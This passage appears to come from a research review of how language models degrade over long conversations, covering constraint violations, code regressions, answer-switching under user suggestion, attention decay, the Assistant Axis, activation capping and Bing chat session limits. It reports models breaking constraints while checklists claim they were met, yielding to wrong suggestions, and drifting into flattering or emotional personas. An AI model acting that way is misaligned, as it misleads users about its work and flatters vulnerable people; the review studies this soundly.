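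The comparison with "Continue." is more informative because both conversations have the same number of turns. Compared with "Continue.", requests for improvement lowered the score for keeping constraints by about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 4. Human raters, who did not know which condition a proposal came from, found a violation in 7.7% of proposals written in one turn and 36.6% of those written under pressure. So the content of the newer requests matters, and inability to recall the constraints can't explain the difference.

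A request for one more component could be read as permission to exceed a limit. A careful assistant would then point out the conflict and ask, but the five commercial models openly renegotiated the limit in only 2 of 282 cases. In 229 cases, the proposal ended with a checklist that included the constraint, and 223 of those checklists marked it as met.

Kruthof also had the model review the brief after the second and fourth turns. The share of proposals that fell short dropped from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93% to 92% for Llama. Llama could already restate the constraints, so another reminder gave it little new information.

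### Changes that break working code

Programming allows a stricter check, because old tests can be rerun after every change. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned 542 small Python tasks into eight-turn conversations. The first turn asks for a function, and the other seven ask for changes. The researchers ran the original task's tests after every reply. When the sixth turn asked to move the function into a class, they changed only how the tests called it.

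All six models passed fewer of the original tests at the end than at the beginning on many tasks, from 40% to 73% of them depending on the model. The table gives the average percentage of tests passed after each request.

| Request | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen3-32B | R1-Distill-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the function | 90.2 | 87.6 | 84.5 | 72.7 | 77.5 | 76.1 |
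| 2. Check inputs for errors | 79.9 | 81.3 | 75.4 | 62.8 | 71.3 | 63.0 |
| 3. Accept more kinds of input | 75.9 | 80.4 | 63.5 | 49.5 | 24.7 | 49.5 |
| 4. Store earlier results | 75.1 | 78.4 | 62.4 | 59.3 | 47.6 | 47.8 |
| 5. Add a feature | 75.1 | 78.5 | 62.3 | 63.8 | 51.4 | 47.8 |
| 6. Turn it into a class | 74.9 | 78.5 | 61.8 | 66.5 | 56.8 | 47.4 |
| 7. Add logging and statistics | 74.8 | 78.3 | 58.8 | 59.7 | 49.9 | 47.7 |
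| 8. Make it faster | 72.4 | 75.8 | 55.0 | 57.9 | 51.7 | 31.6 |

Most of the loss came from the two requests about inputs. GPT-4o lost 14 of its 18 points by the third turn and then stayed almost level until the last. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception. Its largest single loss, 16 points, came when the user asked for faster code. A lapse rate that grew steadily with the number of turns would not produce this pattern.

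Ma and colleagues report that no model showed a sustained recovery. Two recovered partly between the third and sixth turns, when Qwen3-32B rose from 49.5% to 66.5% and R1-Distill-32B rose from 24.7% to 56.8%. Both then fell again, and no model returned to its first-turn score. The averages don't show whether a model only fixed tasks it had failed earlier or also began failing others.

Four of the researchers labelled 384 failures by cause. Excluding 48 that were already present at the first turn, 64% were conflicts between new code and earlier requirements, 24% were lost context, and 12% came from the growing size of the code. The most common conflict was a new check that rejected valid input. For example, a function that adds up a list might correctly return 0 for an empty list until the model adds a check that treats empty lists as errors.

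Some of these conflicts may come from the requests. Every task received the same seven requests, including one to accept numbers written as text and convert them. If the original task requires "12" to stay text, a model that follows this later request breaks the original requirement. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some requests suit some tasks poorly, though each request also told the model to preserve what already worked.

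They then compared two remedies. In one, the user's message began with a recap of all earlier changes. In the other, the system reran the old tests after each reply, and if the program passed fewer than before, the model got one more try, starting from the last working version. From the first turn to the last, DeepSeek-V3's score fell 11.8 points without help, 11.1 with the recap and 3.2 with the tests. Its final scores were 75.8%, 80.1% and 87.9%, but these overstate the benefit of the remedies because the runs that used them started about 3.5 points higher by chance.

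The recap therefore did little to improve the average, as one would expect if the main problem is making new code fit the old. The tests had a built-in advantage because the study used them both to accept or reject a second try and to calculate the final score. They are still a realistic remedy for programmers, who often have such tests. A school that wants its tutor to stop giving away solutions would first have to write a check that detects when a reply contains one.

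### Holding an answer against suggestions

A user can also talk a model out of a correct answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested this on 17 models with multiple-choice medical questions. The model first chooses between the correct answer and one wrong option. At each later turn, the user offers another wrong option and asks whether the model wants to keep its answer or switch. This pressure is mild, because the user gives no argument and does not insist.

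In a second version, the researchers removed the correct answer, and the model should choose "None of the above" and keep rejecting the suggestions. This represents a chatbot that rightly declines to endorse any of a patient's guesses. A question counts as a success only if the model chooses correctly at every step, including the first. GPT-5.2's results, in percentages, were:

| Questions | Correct answer, all options in one message | Correct answer, held to the end | Abstention, held to the end |
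|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exams) | 90.5 | 89.8 | 69.5 |
| JAMA (difficult real cases) | 78.5 | 76.2 | 49.0 |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 84.0 | 81.5 | 48.8 |

GPT-5.2 lost only 0.8 to 2.5 points when it had a correct answer to keep. Guo and colleagues report losses of 21.0, 29.5 and 35.2 points for abstentions, but these figures seem to use the wrong starting point. For all 17 models, the single-message scores in their abstention table are identical to the accuracy scores in their table of correct answers. They also state that Llama 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B abstained at or below the rate of random guessing when all the options appeared at once, which doesn't fit the 61% to 74% in the abstention table.

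The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but GPT-5.2 clearly kept its abstentions less often than its correct answers. By the end, the gap was 20 to 33 points.

Holding an abstention may simply be harder than holding a correct answer. A model that knows the correct answer can compare each suggestion with it, but one that has chosen "None of the above" must judge each suggestion on its own. After abstaining once, GPT-5.2 accepted a wrong suggestion 20.1% of the time on the JAMA cases and 21.4% on MedMCQA. If the same risk applied at each of the three choices, 51% and 49% of abstentions would survive, close to the observed 49.0% and 48.8%. Pressure that builds up over the conversation is therefore not needed to explain the results on these two sets. On MedQA, the risk after the first abstention was only 4.2%, which would leave at least 84%, so the observed 69.5% must have some other cause,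 such as failing to abstain in the first place.

A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly whenever its first choice was correct, but it would also reject a correct diagnosis suggested by a patient. Guo and colleagues therefore also tested whether models that had abstained would accept the correct answer when it was suggested. GPT-5.2 accepted it 89% to 93% of the time, so it could usually tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. The Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters accepted correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate, between 47% and 53%.

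These three models also had the largest losses in the main test. They kept about 13% of their correct answers on the two sets with three stick-or-switch choices per question, and about 6% on MedQA, which has four. Tossing a coin for each choice would keep 12.5% and 6.25%. Their losses look more like trouble with the stick-or-switch format than submission to the user. Including these models raises the mean loss for correct answers on MedQA from 7.6 to 16.4 points.

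### Whether newer models have closed the gap

When Sirdeshmukh and colleagues published the *MultiChallenge* test in 2025, they found that every leading model failed more than half of its conversations. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 41.4%. By April 2026, the website LLM Reference, which collects results on the test, listed a top score of 71.4%.

Part of the rise may come from changes to the test. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) explains that Scale AI changed the LLM judge in March 2026 and revised about 54 tasks to make them less ambiguous. LLM Reference also does not record how testers obtained the top scores. But a rise of 30 points is large enough that models have very probably improved. The best listed model still failed nearly three in ten conversations, though these results predate today's leading models.

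A higher score on *MultiChallenge* does not necessarily mean a smaller gap between single-message and multi-turn performance, because the benchmark has no single-message version of its tasks. A model's score could rise because the model became better at everything. The experiments by Tack and colleagues are better evidence on the gap, and in them GPT 5.5 still lost accuracy when a request changed over several turns.

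Even the leading model on EvolIF, GPT-5, scored only 66.4%, according to *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a newer test of long dialogues. EvolIF makes its instructions harder as the conversation continues. SysBench measures how well models follow instructions at each of five turns. *When Instructions Change* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model's SysBench score fell from 70.5% to 52.3% over those turns. A decline that large is not inevitable, since the score of a 32-billion-parameter model trained specifically to track changing instructions changed by only 4.2 points.

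### What turn-by-turn scores hide

Many tests of programming conversations check each reply only against the newest request, so they would miss the losses that Ma and colleagues found. If the user asks at the fourth turn for the program to store results and it does, the reply passes, even if the program no longer accepts an input that worked at the first turn.

Suppose each of eight turns adds one requirement, and every reply meets the newest one. The second reply permanently breaks the first requirement, and the fifth reply permanently breaks another. The score then depends on what the tester counts:

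| Rule for scoring | Score |
|---|---|
| The newest requirement at each turn | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| Each requirement, if any reply ever met it | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| All requirements so far, checked at every turn | 25 of 36 (69%) |
| All requirements, checked at the last turn | 6 of 8 (75%) |

Only the last two scores reveal the loss. Checking everything at every turn also shows when the loss happened, and early breaks lower the score more because they last longer. Even then, an average over many sessions can't show how many sessions had no breaks.

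*DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, credited models with an additional 13.5% of criteria when it counted a criterion as met if any reply satisfied it, instead of requiring the last reply to do so. The right scoring rule depends on the criterion. A chatbot may need to give an emergency number only once, but if it promises not to suggest a certain medicine, it has to keep that promise in every reply.

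Checking every turn is difficult unless a program can do it. *DistressBench* asked clinicians to label the quality of each turn, then withdrew the results because the clinicians hardly agreed. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.03 for individual turns, compared with 0.64 when they graded the last reply of the same conversations against a list of criteria.

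## Experiments that edit the history or read the model's internal state

Scoring every turn can show when a model stops following a requirement, but not whether the cause is the length of the history, its topics or the model's own lapses. Some researchers have separated these causes by editing the history and keeping everything else the same. Others have examined the model's internal state as it replies.

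### Mistakes planted in the history

Imitation learning theory suggests that a mistake in an otherwise identical history should make later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with their running-total task. They wrote histories in which a chosen share of the model's earlier totals were wrong, then checked its accuracy at turn 100. They did not penalise a reply merely because an earlier total was wrong.

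Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a clean history, but they also got worse as errors were added. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They attribute it to language models learning to continue text in the most likely way, because after a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely.

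Qwen3 models that reason before replying did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trained them to reach correct answers instead of plausible continuations. Another is that the software removes their old reasoning from the history, so they work through each turn from scratch. Reasoning did not prevent o3 or DeepSeek-R1 from doing worse when Laban and colleagues split problems over several messages, so it may help mainly when each step is easy to redo.

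*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes a narrower test in which researchers added ten to a counter in the model's earlier output. The wrong value persisted in later replies. With a reminder of the true value before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. A model normally gets a counter's last value from its previous line, so the test shows that the model uses its earlier output, but not that one error causes new ones.

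A model's accuracy on a fresh problem does not always indicate how well it will do after mistakes earlier in the conversation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares models' accuracy on the same problems with and without mistaken assistant replies in the history. With two mistaken replies, the rank correlation between the two accuracies was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 0.13 for GPT-4.1. A low correlation can also arise when a model does about equally well on most problems, so GPT-4.1's figure alone doesn't show that it is easily misled.

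### Replacing every earlier reply

Planted errors may not resemble the ones models make themselves. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* therefore started from completed conversations. It gave five models 627 problems from Laban and colleagues' six tasks, both in a single message and split across several. Splitting the problems lowered the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B.

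Grok scored highest when the problem came in one message, but Luna's score dropped least when the problem was split across several messages, so the ranking by single replies differed from the ranking by robustness over turns. Five models are too few to show that the two rankings are unrelated, and Luna's and Grok's drops differ by less than three points.

The researchers then replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the same model write a new final reply. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041). This gain is about a seventh of the average loss from splitting the problems.

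The average combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on the task of issuing commands to other software, where all five models improved, but fell by 0.133 on Python programming. This may be because an earlier draft of a program can be useful even if it contains mistakes, while a wrong command may only lead to another. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149 across all tasks, so its earlier replies helped it on balance.

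Replacing long replies with one word also shortens the history, which could have caused the gain. To check, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply, although the token counts still differed substantially. On 264 conversations, the short replacement raised scores by 0.069 and the long one by 0.068. The gain therefore came from removing the replies' content rather than from shortening the conversation.

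Both gains are larger than 0.027 because they come from a different sample, which excludes conversations with no earlier reply to replace. Estimates from this sample are less precise.

### Replacing one reply at a time

The researchers next looked for the individual replies that caused the poor results. They selected 237 conversations that had gone badly. On the four tasks with right or wrong answers, the model had solved the problem when it came in one message but failed when it came in pieces. On the other two tasks, splitting the problem had lowered the score by at least 0.10. The researchers replaced one earlier reply at a time with "Acknowledged", replayed the user's later messages and had the model write all of its later replies again. They repeated this for each earlier reply, about six times per conversation.

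In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%), at least one of these edits raised the final score. The average gain can still be only 0.027 because it covers every conversation, including the many that had gone well and could only get worse. When the researchers replaced all the earlier replies on tasks with right or wrong answers, 303 of 595 failures became successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. More than a quarter of the outcomes changed, yet the success rate rose by only 5.6 percentage points.

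The 63.7% figure excludes the successes and counts only the best of about six attempts. When each edit is counted separately and each conversation has equal weight, 31.5% of the edits helped, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% did harm.

Even 31.5% probably overstates what the edits achieved. On the tasks with right or wrong answers, every selected conversation had already failed, so a new run could only match or beat the old score. Results also vary by chance between runs, even at temperature zero. The researchers ran the edit with the largest effect from each of 60 conversations three times in total, and the kind of result varied in 17 of them. If each rerun of a failed conversation had a 15% chance of success even when the edit did nothing, six independent reruns would include at least one success in 62% of conversations.

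To separate the effect of the edit from that of rerunning the conversation, the researchers took 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations and compared each edited version with a new run that kept the original reply. Of 219 edits, 57 helped and 35 did harm, with an average gain of 0.085. The average gain was 0.148 in the main experiment, which used the old failed run for comparison. The two sets of conversations differ, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much rerunning contributed. Individual replies do have an effect, but it is smaller than the 63.7% suggests.

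In the same 40 conversations, replacing all the earlier replies raised scores by 0.358 compared with keeping the history and generating a new final reply. One edit often isn't enough, perhaps because the same mistake appears in several replies. There was also no simple rule for choosing which reply to remove. An edit's effect was almost unrelated to the reply's distance from the end of the conversation.

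All of these replays keep the user's original messages. A real user who received only "Acknowledged" in reply would have written something different, so the results show how a model's replies affect the model but not how they affect the user.

### Leaving replies out of real conversations

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, asked whether models need their earlier replies at all in ordinary chats. They took real conversations from two public collections and had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer the user's messages with different amounts of history. GPT-5 then compared each answer with one written from the full history:

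| What the model reads besides the newest message | Result compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| User's messages, with a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often as good or better |
| Only the previous turn | Often as good |
| User's messages, with a placeholder for each reply | Slightly lower quality, equally on topic |
| Nothing | Much worse |

This is partly because many messages barely depend on the conversation. About 36% of the users' messages after the first made sense on their own. A model can answer these well without the history, but good answers to them are little evidence of how it will do in a session where a rule from the first message still applies.

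In the main experiment, the earlier replies came from the original chats, so the tested models were mostly given another model's replies. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own replies instead, omitting them often worked about as well as keeping them. On split maths problems, omitting them recovered part of the lost accuracy.

Keeping the model's earlier replies in the history sometimes caused errors that Huang and colleagues call context pollution. In one chat, a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for mapping complex data, and later asked to use t-SNE instead. The model carried over a setting that suited only the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. In another chat, a user asked a model to reflect on some code, but it wrote a new version instead. A judge found such problems in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14%), across 39% of the conversations.

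For 96 of these faulty replies, Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier assistant replies in the conversation with unrelated text of the same length, taken from Wikipedia or a collection of Python code. When GPT-5.2 answered again, the judge found none of the original faults. One new reply contained an apology for the earlier replies, with the remark that "they were unrelated garbage text".

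Most of these faults had to disappear whatever had caused them, because a setting can't carry over from old code that is no longer in the history. Some might also have disappeared by chance in a new run with the original replies, but the test didn't include one. The test does show that unrelated text of the same length doesn't produce these faults. The comparison in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* is stronger evidence, because it measures whether the final answer was correct.

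Both studies conclude that deleting every reply is a poor general remedy. Users often refer to something the model wrote, such as the second item in a list. For agents that act on other software, a cleaned history can also hide an unresolved problem. An agent with no record of booking the wrong flight, for example, may never cancel it. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports harm from this kind of mismatch between the history and the state of the world.

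### Attention to the system prompt

An older explanation for drift concerns attention, which lets a language model use earlier text. For each new token, each of the model's attention heads divides a total weight of 1 among all the tokens so far and combines information from them in those proportions. If a head spread its weight evenly, a 200-token system prompt would receive 20% of it in a 1,000-token conversation and 2% in a 10,000-token one.

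In *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed that this dilution makes personas fade. They gave two copies of LLaMA-2-chat-70B each their own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French, and had them talk to each other. To test a copy at a given turn, they replaced its partner's message with a fixed question and had a program score the answer, for example by how likely it was to be French.

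The scores, averaged over 200 conversations, fell significantly within eight turns. The tested copy also began to follow its partner's system prompt, which it had never been shown. It could only have picked this up from the partner's messages, so it was imitating what it read as well as losing its own persona.

Li and colleagues then tracked attention in the smaller LLaMA-2-7B. In the attention head they plotted, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply, but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They acknowledge that this shows only that attention and persona decline together. They also measured attention and persona in models of different sizes.

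One proposed explanation for the pattern treats each token as a direction in a high-dimensional space. Suppose the system prompt's tokens all lie in a narrow cone. In a simplified model, attention adds up earlier directions with positive weights, so a sum of directions from the cone stays in or near it. The language model's own words therefore remain close to the system prompt, which would explain the level stretch within a reply. The user's words can point outside the cone, and when they do, the smallest cone that contains all the tokens becomes wider.

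As the cone widens, the original cone fills a smaller fraction of it. Going from d₁ to d₂ dimensions shrinks that fraction roughly in proportion to ε^(d₂ − d₁), where ε is a number below 1 that sets how far a token may lie outside the cone. With ε = 0.1, adding three dimensions shrinks the fraction about a thousandfold.

The argument leaves out several components of a real model, and it compares the sizes of cones, not attention weights. It also attributes the decline to the user's words. In the experiments with replaced replies, outcomes changed even though the user's words stayed the same, so falling attention of this kind can't be the only cause.

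### Restoring the lost attention

If the system prompt gets too little attention, one remedy is to give it more. Li and colleagues' method, split-softmax, changes the weights in every attention head. If π is the total weight on the system prompt, the method raises it to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights so that the total remains 1:

new weight = old weight × π^k / π for tokens in the system prompt

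new weight = old weight × (1 − π^k) / (1 − π) for all other tokens.

With k = 0.5, a system prompt that received 4% of the weight would receive 20%. A smaller k gives it still more.

This takes attention away from everything else, including the user's question. Li and colleagues tested the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found that stronger settings kept the persona better but lowered scores. For the same drop in MMLU score, split-softmax kept the persona at least as well as repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, although repetition did better in the later turns. Split-softmax also used no extra space in the context window. The comparison used only five personas in 20 pairings, and the method needs access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models do not have.

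More than two years later, Leins and colleagues still describe attention decay as a hypothesis. Xiang (2026) tested it more directly in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, using models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written passage, and measured how far apart the model's internal states remained. Because the passage was the same, any remaining difference had to come from the prompts.

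In most layers of the trained models, the difference shrank roughly as t^(−0.6), where t is the number of tokens after the prompt, so a passage ten times as long left about a quarter of the difference. Xiang then increased attention to the prompt by an amount meant to offset its falling share. In one of the last layers of the smallest model, Pythia-160m, the size of the exponent fell from 0.65 to 0.25, where 0 would mean no fading. An equal boost in attention to the beginning of the passage lowered it only to 0.53. Attention to the prompt therefore affects how quickly the prompt's influence fades, at least in small models.

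The full boost increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16%. At half strength, the exponent was 0.48 and perplexity rose by 2.6%. When Xiang told a small Qwen model to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens, the half-strength boost raised the share of texts entirely in French from 31% to 94%. Such boosts sometimes also make models repeat the instruction in their answers.

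Evidence from conversations is weaker. Over eight turns with a larger Qwen model, attention boosts that grew with the length of the text tended to make the model follow instructions better, but a constant boost of the same average strength worked just as well. Extra attention to an instruction can make a model follow it more closely even if lost attention was not why the model broke it.

Xiang also shows that attention weights are a poor measure of influence. Trained models put much of their attention on the first token or on punctuation, even though these carry no information specific to the prompt. The share of attention that Li and colleagues plotted may therefore not show how much the system prompt still affected the replies. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, the amount of attention Qwen3-14B gave to a reply also did not indicate whether replacing that reply would help.

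When the models wrote the text themselves, it usually stayed in the prompt's language. After 512 tokens, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the text with more than 80% accuracy, although it could no longer detect smaller differences in the prompt's wording. Opening sentences in French, for example, make more French likely. A model's own earlier text can therefore preserve an instruction as well as spread a mistake, depending on how the conversation began.

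### Finding the default persona inside a model

Attention shows where a model draws its information from. Researchers can also look for the persona itself in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer for each token. *The Assistant Axis* does this with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant and tutor to ghost and pirate. A model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role, and also answered them as itself. Another model removed the answers that did not fit the role. The researchers then averaged the first model's activations over the remaining answers to get one list of numbers for each role and one for the default assistant. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average of the fully played roles to the default assistant.

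A separate analysis found nearly the same direction without using the default assistant. The researchers looked for the main way the roles differed from each other and found consultants and reviewers at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. The default assistant was very close to the consultants' end.

Changing the activations along this direction also changed the model's behaviour. Asked its name while playing a debugger, Qwen normally replied that it was a language model called Qwen. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. But the axis is only one way to measure a persona. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction as a scale and does not treat it as the only one that could represent the assistant.

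### Which conversations move the default

The researchers then had the three models talk with simulated users for up to 15 turns, without a system prompt. Three other models played the user, to reduce the influence of any one model's habits. The researchers ran 100 conversations for each combination of model, simulated user and subject.

In conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed near the assistant end, with slight drift. They moved much further away when the user discussed emotional problems, as in therapy, or questioned them about AI and self-awareness. This held for all three models and all three simulated users. The coding result may depend on conversation length, since *ContextEcho* (2026) reports substantial drift for some models in much longer coding sessions.

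The models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when users asked for checklists, technical explanations or edits. The models moved away from it when users demanded that they examine their own nature, asked for writing in a particular voice, or disclosed distress. The content of the newest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply.

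The researchers conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on its previous position. That may be too strong, because a message from a therapy conversation also shows what kind of conversation it belongs to. The message would therefore help predict the model's position even if the earlier turns had caused the drift. A better test would put the same final message after different histories.

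To limit the drift, the researchers set a minimum position on the axis. This method, activation capping, changes the activations h at a layer to

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, h·v is the model's position along it, and τ is the minimum. If the minimum is 10 and the position is 7, the method adds 3 units in the assistant's direction. If the position is 12, nothing changes. The researchers set the minimum at the 25th percentile of positions in their collected answers, which was about the default assistant's average. They applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence hardly changed.

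They then replayed the user messages from a few conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was waking up, and mentioned that their family was worried. Without the cap, Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With it, Qwen was more cautious and encouraged healthier behaviour. In others, the capped models suggested that isolated users also talk to other people. These cases show that position on the axis can affect how a model treats a user, but they are too few to show how often capping would help. All three models are open-weight, and none used reasoning.

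Capping protects only the default persona. It would probably make a model worse at playing HAL 9000, because it pushes the model back towards the assistant. It might not help the algebra tutor either, since tutors and teachers already lie near the assistant end of the axis. A tutor that starts solving the equations could break the school's rule without moving along that axis.

### How a persona can fade towards a default that also moves

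Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that assigned characters fade towards the default persona, whereas *The Assistant Axis* shows that models also leave the default without being asked to. Both findings make sense if a long conversation keeps pulling the model towards the persona that suits that conversation, rather than always back to the default.

Gaston and Lestat faded fastest during everyday requests, which resemble the messages that hold a model at the assistant end. In the therapy and philosophy conversations, the model had no assigned character, and the user addressed it as a confidant or a conscious being instead of an assistant. So a model can drift towards the assistant persona or away from it, depending on the persona it starts with and what the user writes.

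The default can move without a user. Ko and Geiping cite an Anthropic report that in about 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made mostly of symbols. One suggested explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerates the tendencies in the other's last message.

However, the two studies measure different things. Luz de Araujo and colleagues scored what the models wrote, while the Assistant Axis measures internal activity along one direction. A model could switch from sounding like Lestat to sounding like another vampire while barely moving along that axis. To test the explanation directly, researchers could assign a model a character and have a distressed user talk to it. The model should move towards the assistant end if personas always return to the default, but it should stay away from that end, even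 as the assigned character fades, if the subject of the conversation determines how the persona drifts.

### Attention, self-influence and topic compared

Length alone explains little of the decline. Hundreds of repetitions of "Acknowledged" were as harmless as one, and the largest models Sinha and colleagues tested were nearly perfect after 100 correct turns. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' comparison of free and scripted conversations supports the same conclusion.

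This does not rule out attention as a cause, because attention depends on the text's content as well as its length. Several worked solutions in an algebra lesson may draw attention away from the rule more than the same amount of filler would. Earlier replies may then influence later ones partly through attention, so evidence for one explanation isn't necessarily evidence against the other.

Lost attention could still explain why Kruthof's models broke constraints they were able to restate. Asking about a constraint directs attention to it, and the models may have given it much less weight while writing the proposal.

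The influence of earlier replies has the best experimental support, because researchers changed the replies and kept the user's messages fixed. That evidence comes mainly from tasks with correct answers, and the average effect is small. The main support for standing instructions is Kwan and colleagues' experiment, in which better earlier replies raised weaker models' scores. The evidence for personas is less direct. LLaMA-2 adopted its partner's persona, and the large models that Choi and colleagues studied built on pasts they had invented, but neither study replaced a model's own replies to see whether its character recovered.

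Topic best explains which way a default persona moves. But the newest message can't be the whole cause, because in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' experiments, characters faded even when that message was always the same test question.

For the algebra tutor, we can test each explanation with a different edit at turn 30. If attention to the rule has faded, repeating the rule should help. If the tutor is copying its earlier solutions, replacing them with guiding questions should help, even if the rule stays at the top. If the student's pleas are causing the lapses, replacing them with a neutral request for the next step should make a lapse less likely.

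## Long conversations in real use

In February 2023, about a week after opening its Bing chatbot to early users, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that did not fit "our designed tone". Fortune (2023) recounts a Washington Post exchange in which the chatbot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" after learning that the user was a journalist.

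Microsoft suggested two causes. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. According to gHacks' *More Chatting, More Learning*, Microsoft's testers had not run into the problem because their sessions were not usually "long or intricate".

In a second post with the same main title, Microsoft announced a cap of 5 turns per session and 50 per day. At the session limit, users had to start a new topic with an empty history. Microsoft then raised the session limit to 6 turns and added a turn counter, and by the end of March users were reporting limits of 20 per session and 200 per day, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023). The first cap kept chats shorter than the lengths where the trouble began, but it didn't make the model steadier. The limit of 20 let chats run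 past those lengths again, so by then Microsoft had either improved the model or accepted more risk.

### How many conversations get that long

When Microsoft introduced the cap, it said that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If that count includes the chatbot's messages, 50 messages are 25 turns. Either way, few Bing chats were close in length to the 100-turn dialogues in which the Lestat and Gaston personas faded. The 14-turn and 15-turn tests were also longer than most people needed.

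The 1% is a share of conversations, so we can't tell from it how many users have ever had a long one. If each user has 100 conversations, every user could have one long conversation, or 1% of users could have only long ones. Long conversations also make up a larger share of messages than of conversations. If the other 99% averaged six messages each, the longest 1% would contain at least 8% of all messages.

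These figures describe a search chatbot in its first weeks, and people now use assistants for much more than search. Sessions with coding agents, which are models that read and edit files and run commands, can last far longer. The 57 recorded sessions in *ContextEcho* range from 28 to 2,484 turns, with an average of 214. Volunteers donated these sessions, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common such long sessions are.

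### Persona drift in recorded coding sessions

The sessions came from 29 people who used Claude Code or Codex CLI, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. At chosen points, the researchers asked each question in a temporary copy of the conversation, as Luo and Laban did, after telling the model to set the coding task aside. The full set has 25 questions, including "Who are you?" and "Are we friends?". The main results use the five questions about coding, such as which programming language the model likes best and whether it gets tired of helping with bugs.

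Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers from 0 to 3. An answer that disclaimed personal preferences scored 3, and one that stated them without qualification scored 0. As a control, the models answered the same questions after meaningless filler text that matched the real session's length and turn structure. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session. In most of the tests, the models read a window of about 30,000 characters, not the whole session.

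The researchers compared 23 models on one session of 1,242 turns, in which the agent and user exchanged 9,643 messages, called steps. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the models. The table shows some of the results. Each is an average over 12 points in the session, except the result for Kimi K2.6, which comes from a single point.

| Model | After filler | After the real session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
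| Kimi K2.6 | 2.40 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

A model can have a small gap without behaving like a reserved assistant. Opus 4.1 already stated preferences after the filler, so its score had little room to fall. GPT-4o had a larger gap but still disclaimed preferences much more often than Opus.

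Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the replies in this session, so nearly all the models were reading another model's words. Some of the gap may come from the models imitating Claude's style. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested how all 23 models drift in their own sessions.

Drift appeared very early. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after the first step. Haiku 4.5 reached 0.64 by step 5, and Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.04 at step 5 to 0.68 at step 25. Opus 4.1 showed no clear drift in 1,500 steps. In a test of Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, the gap was already there at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly later.

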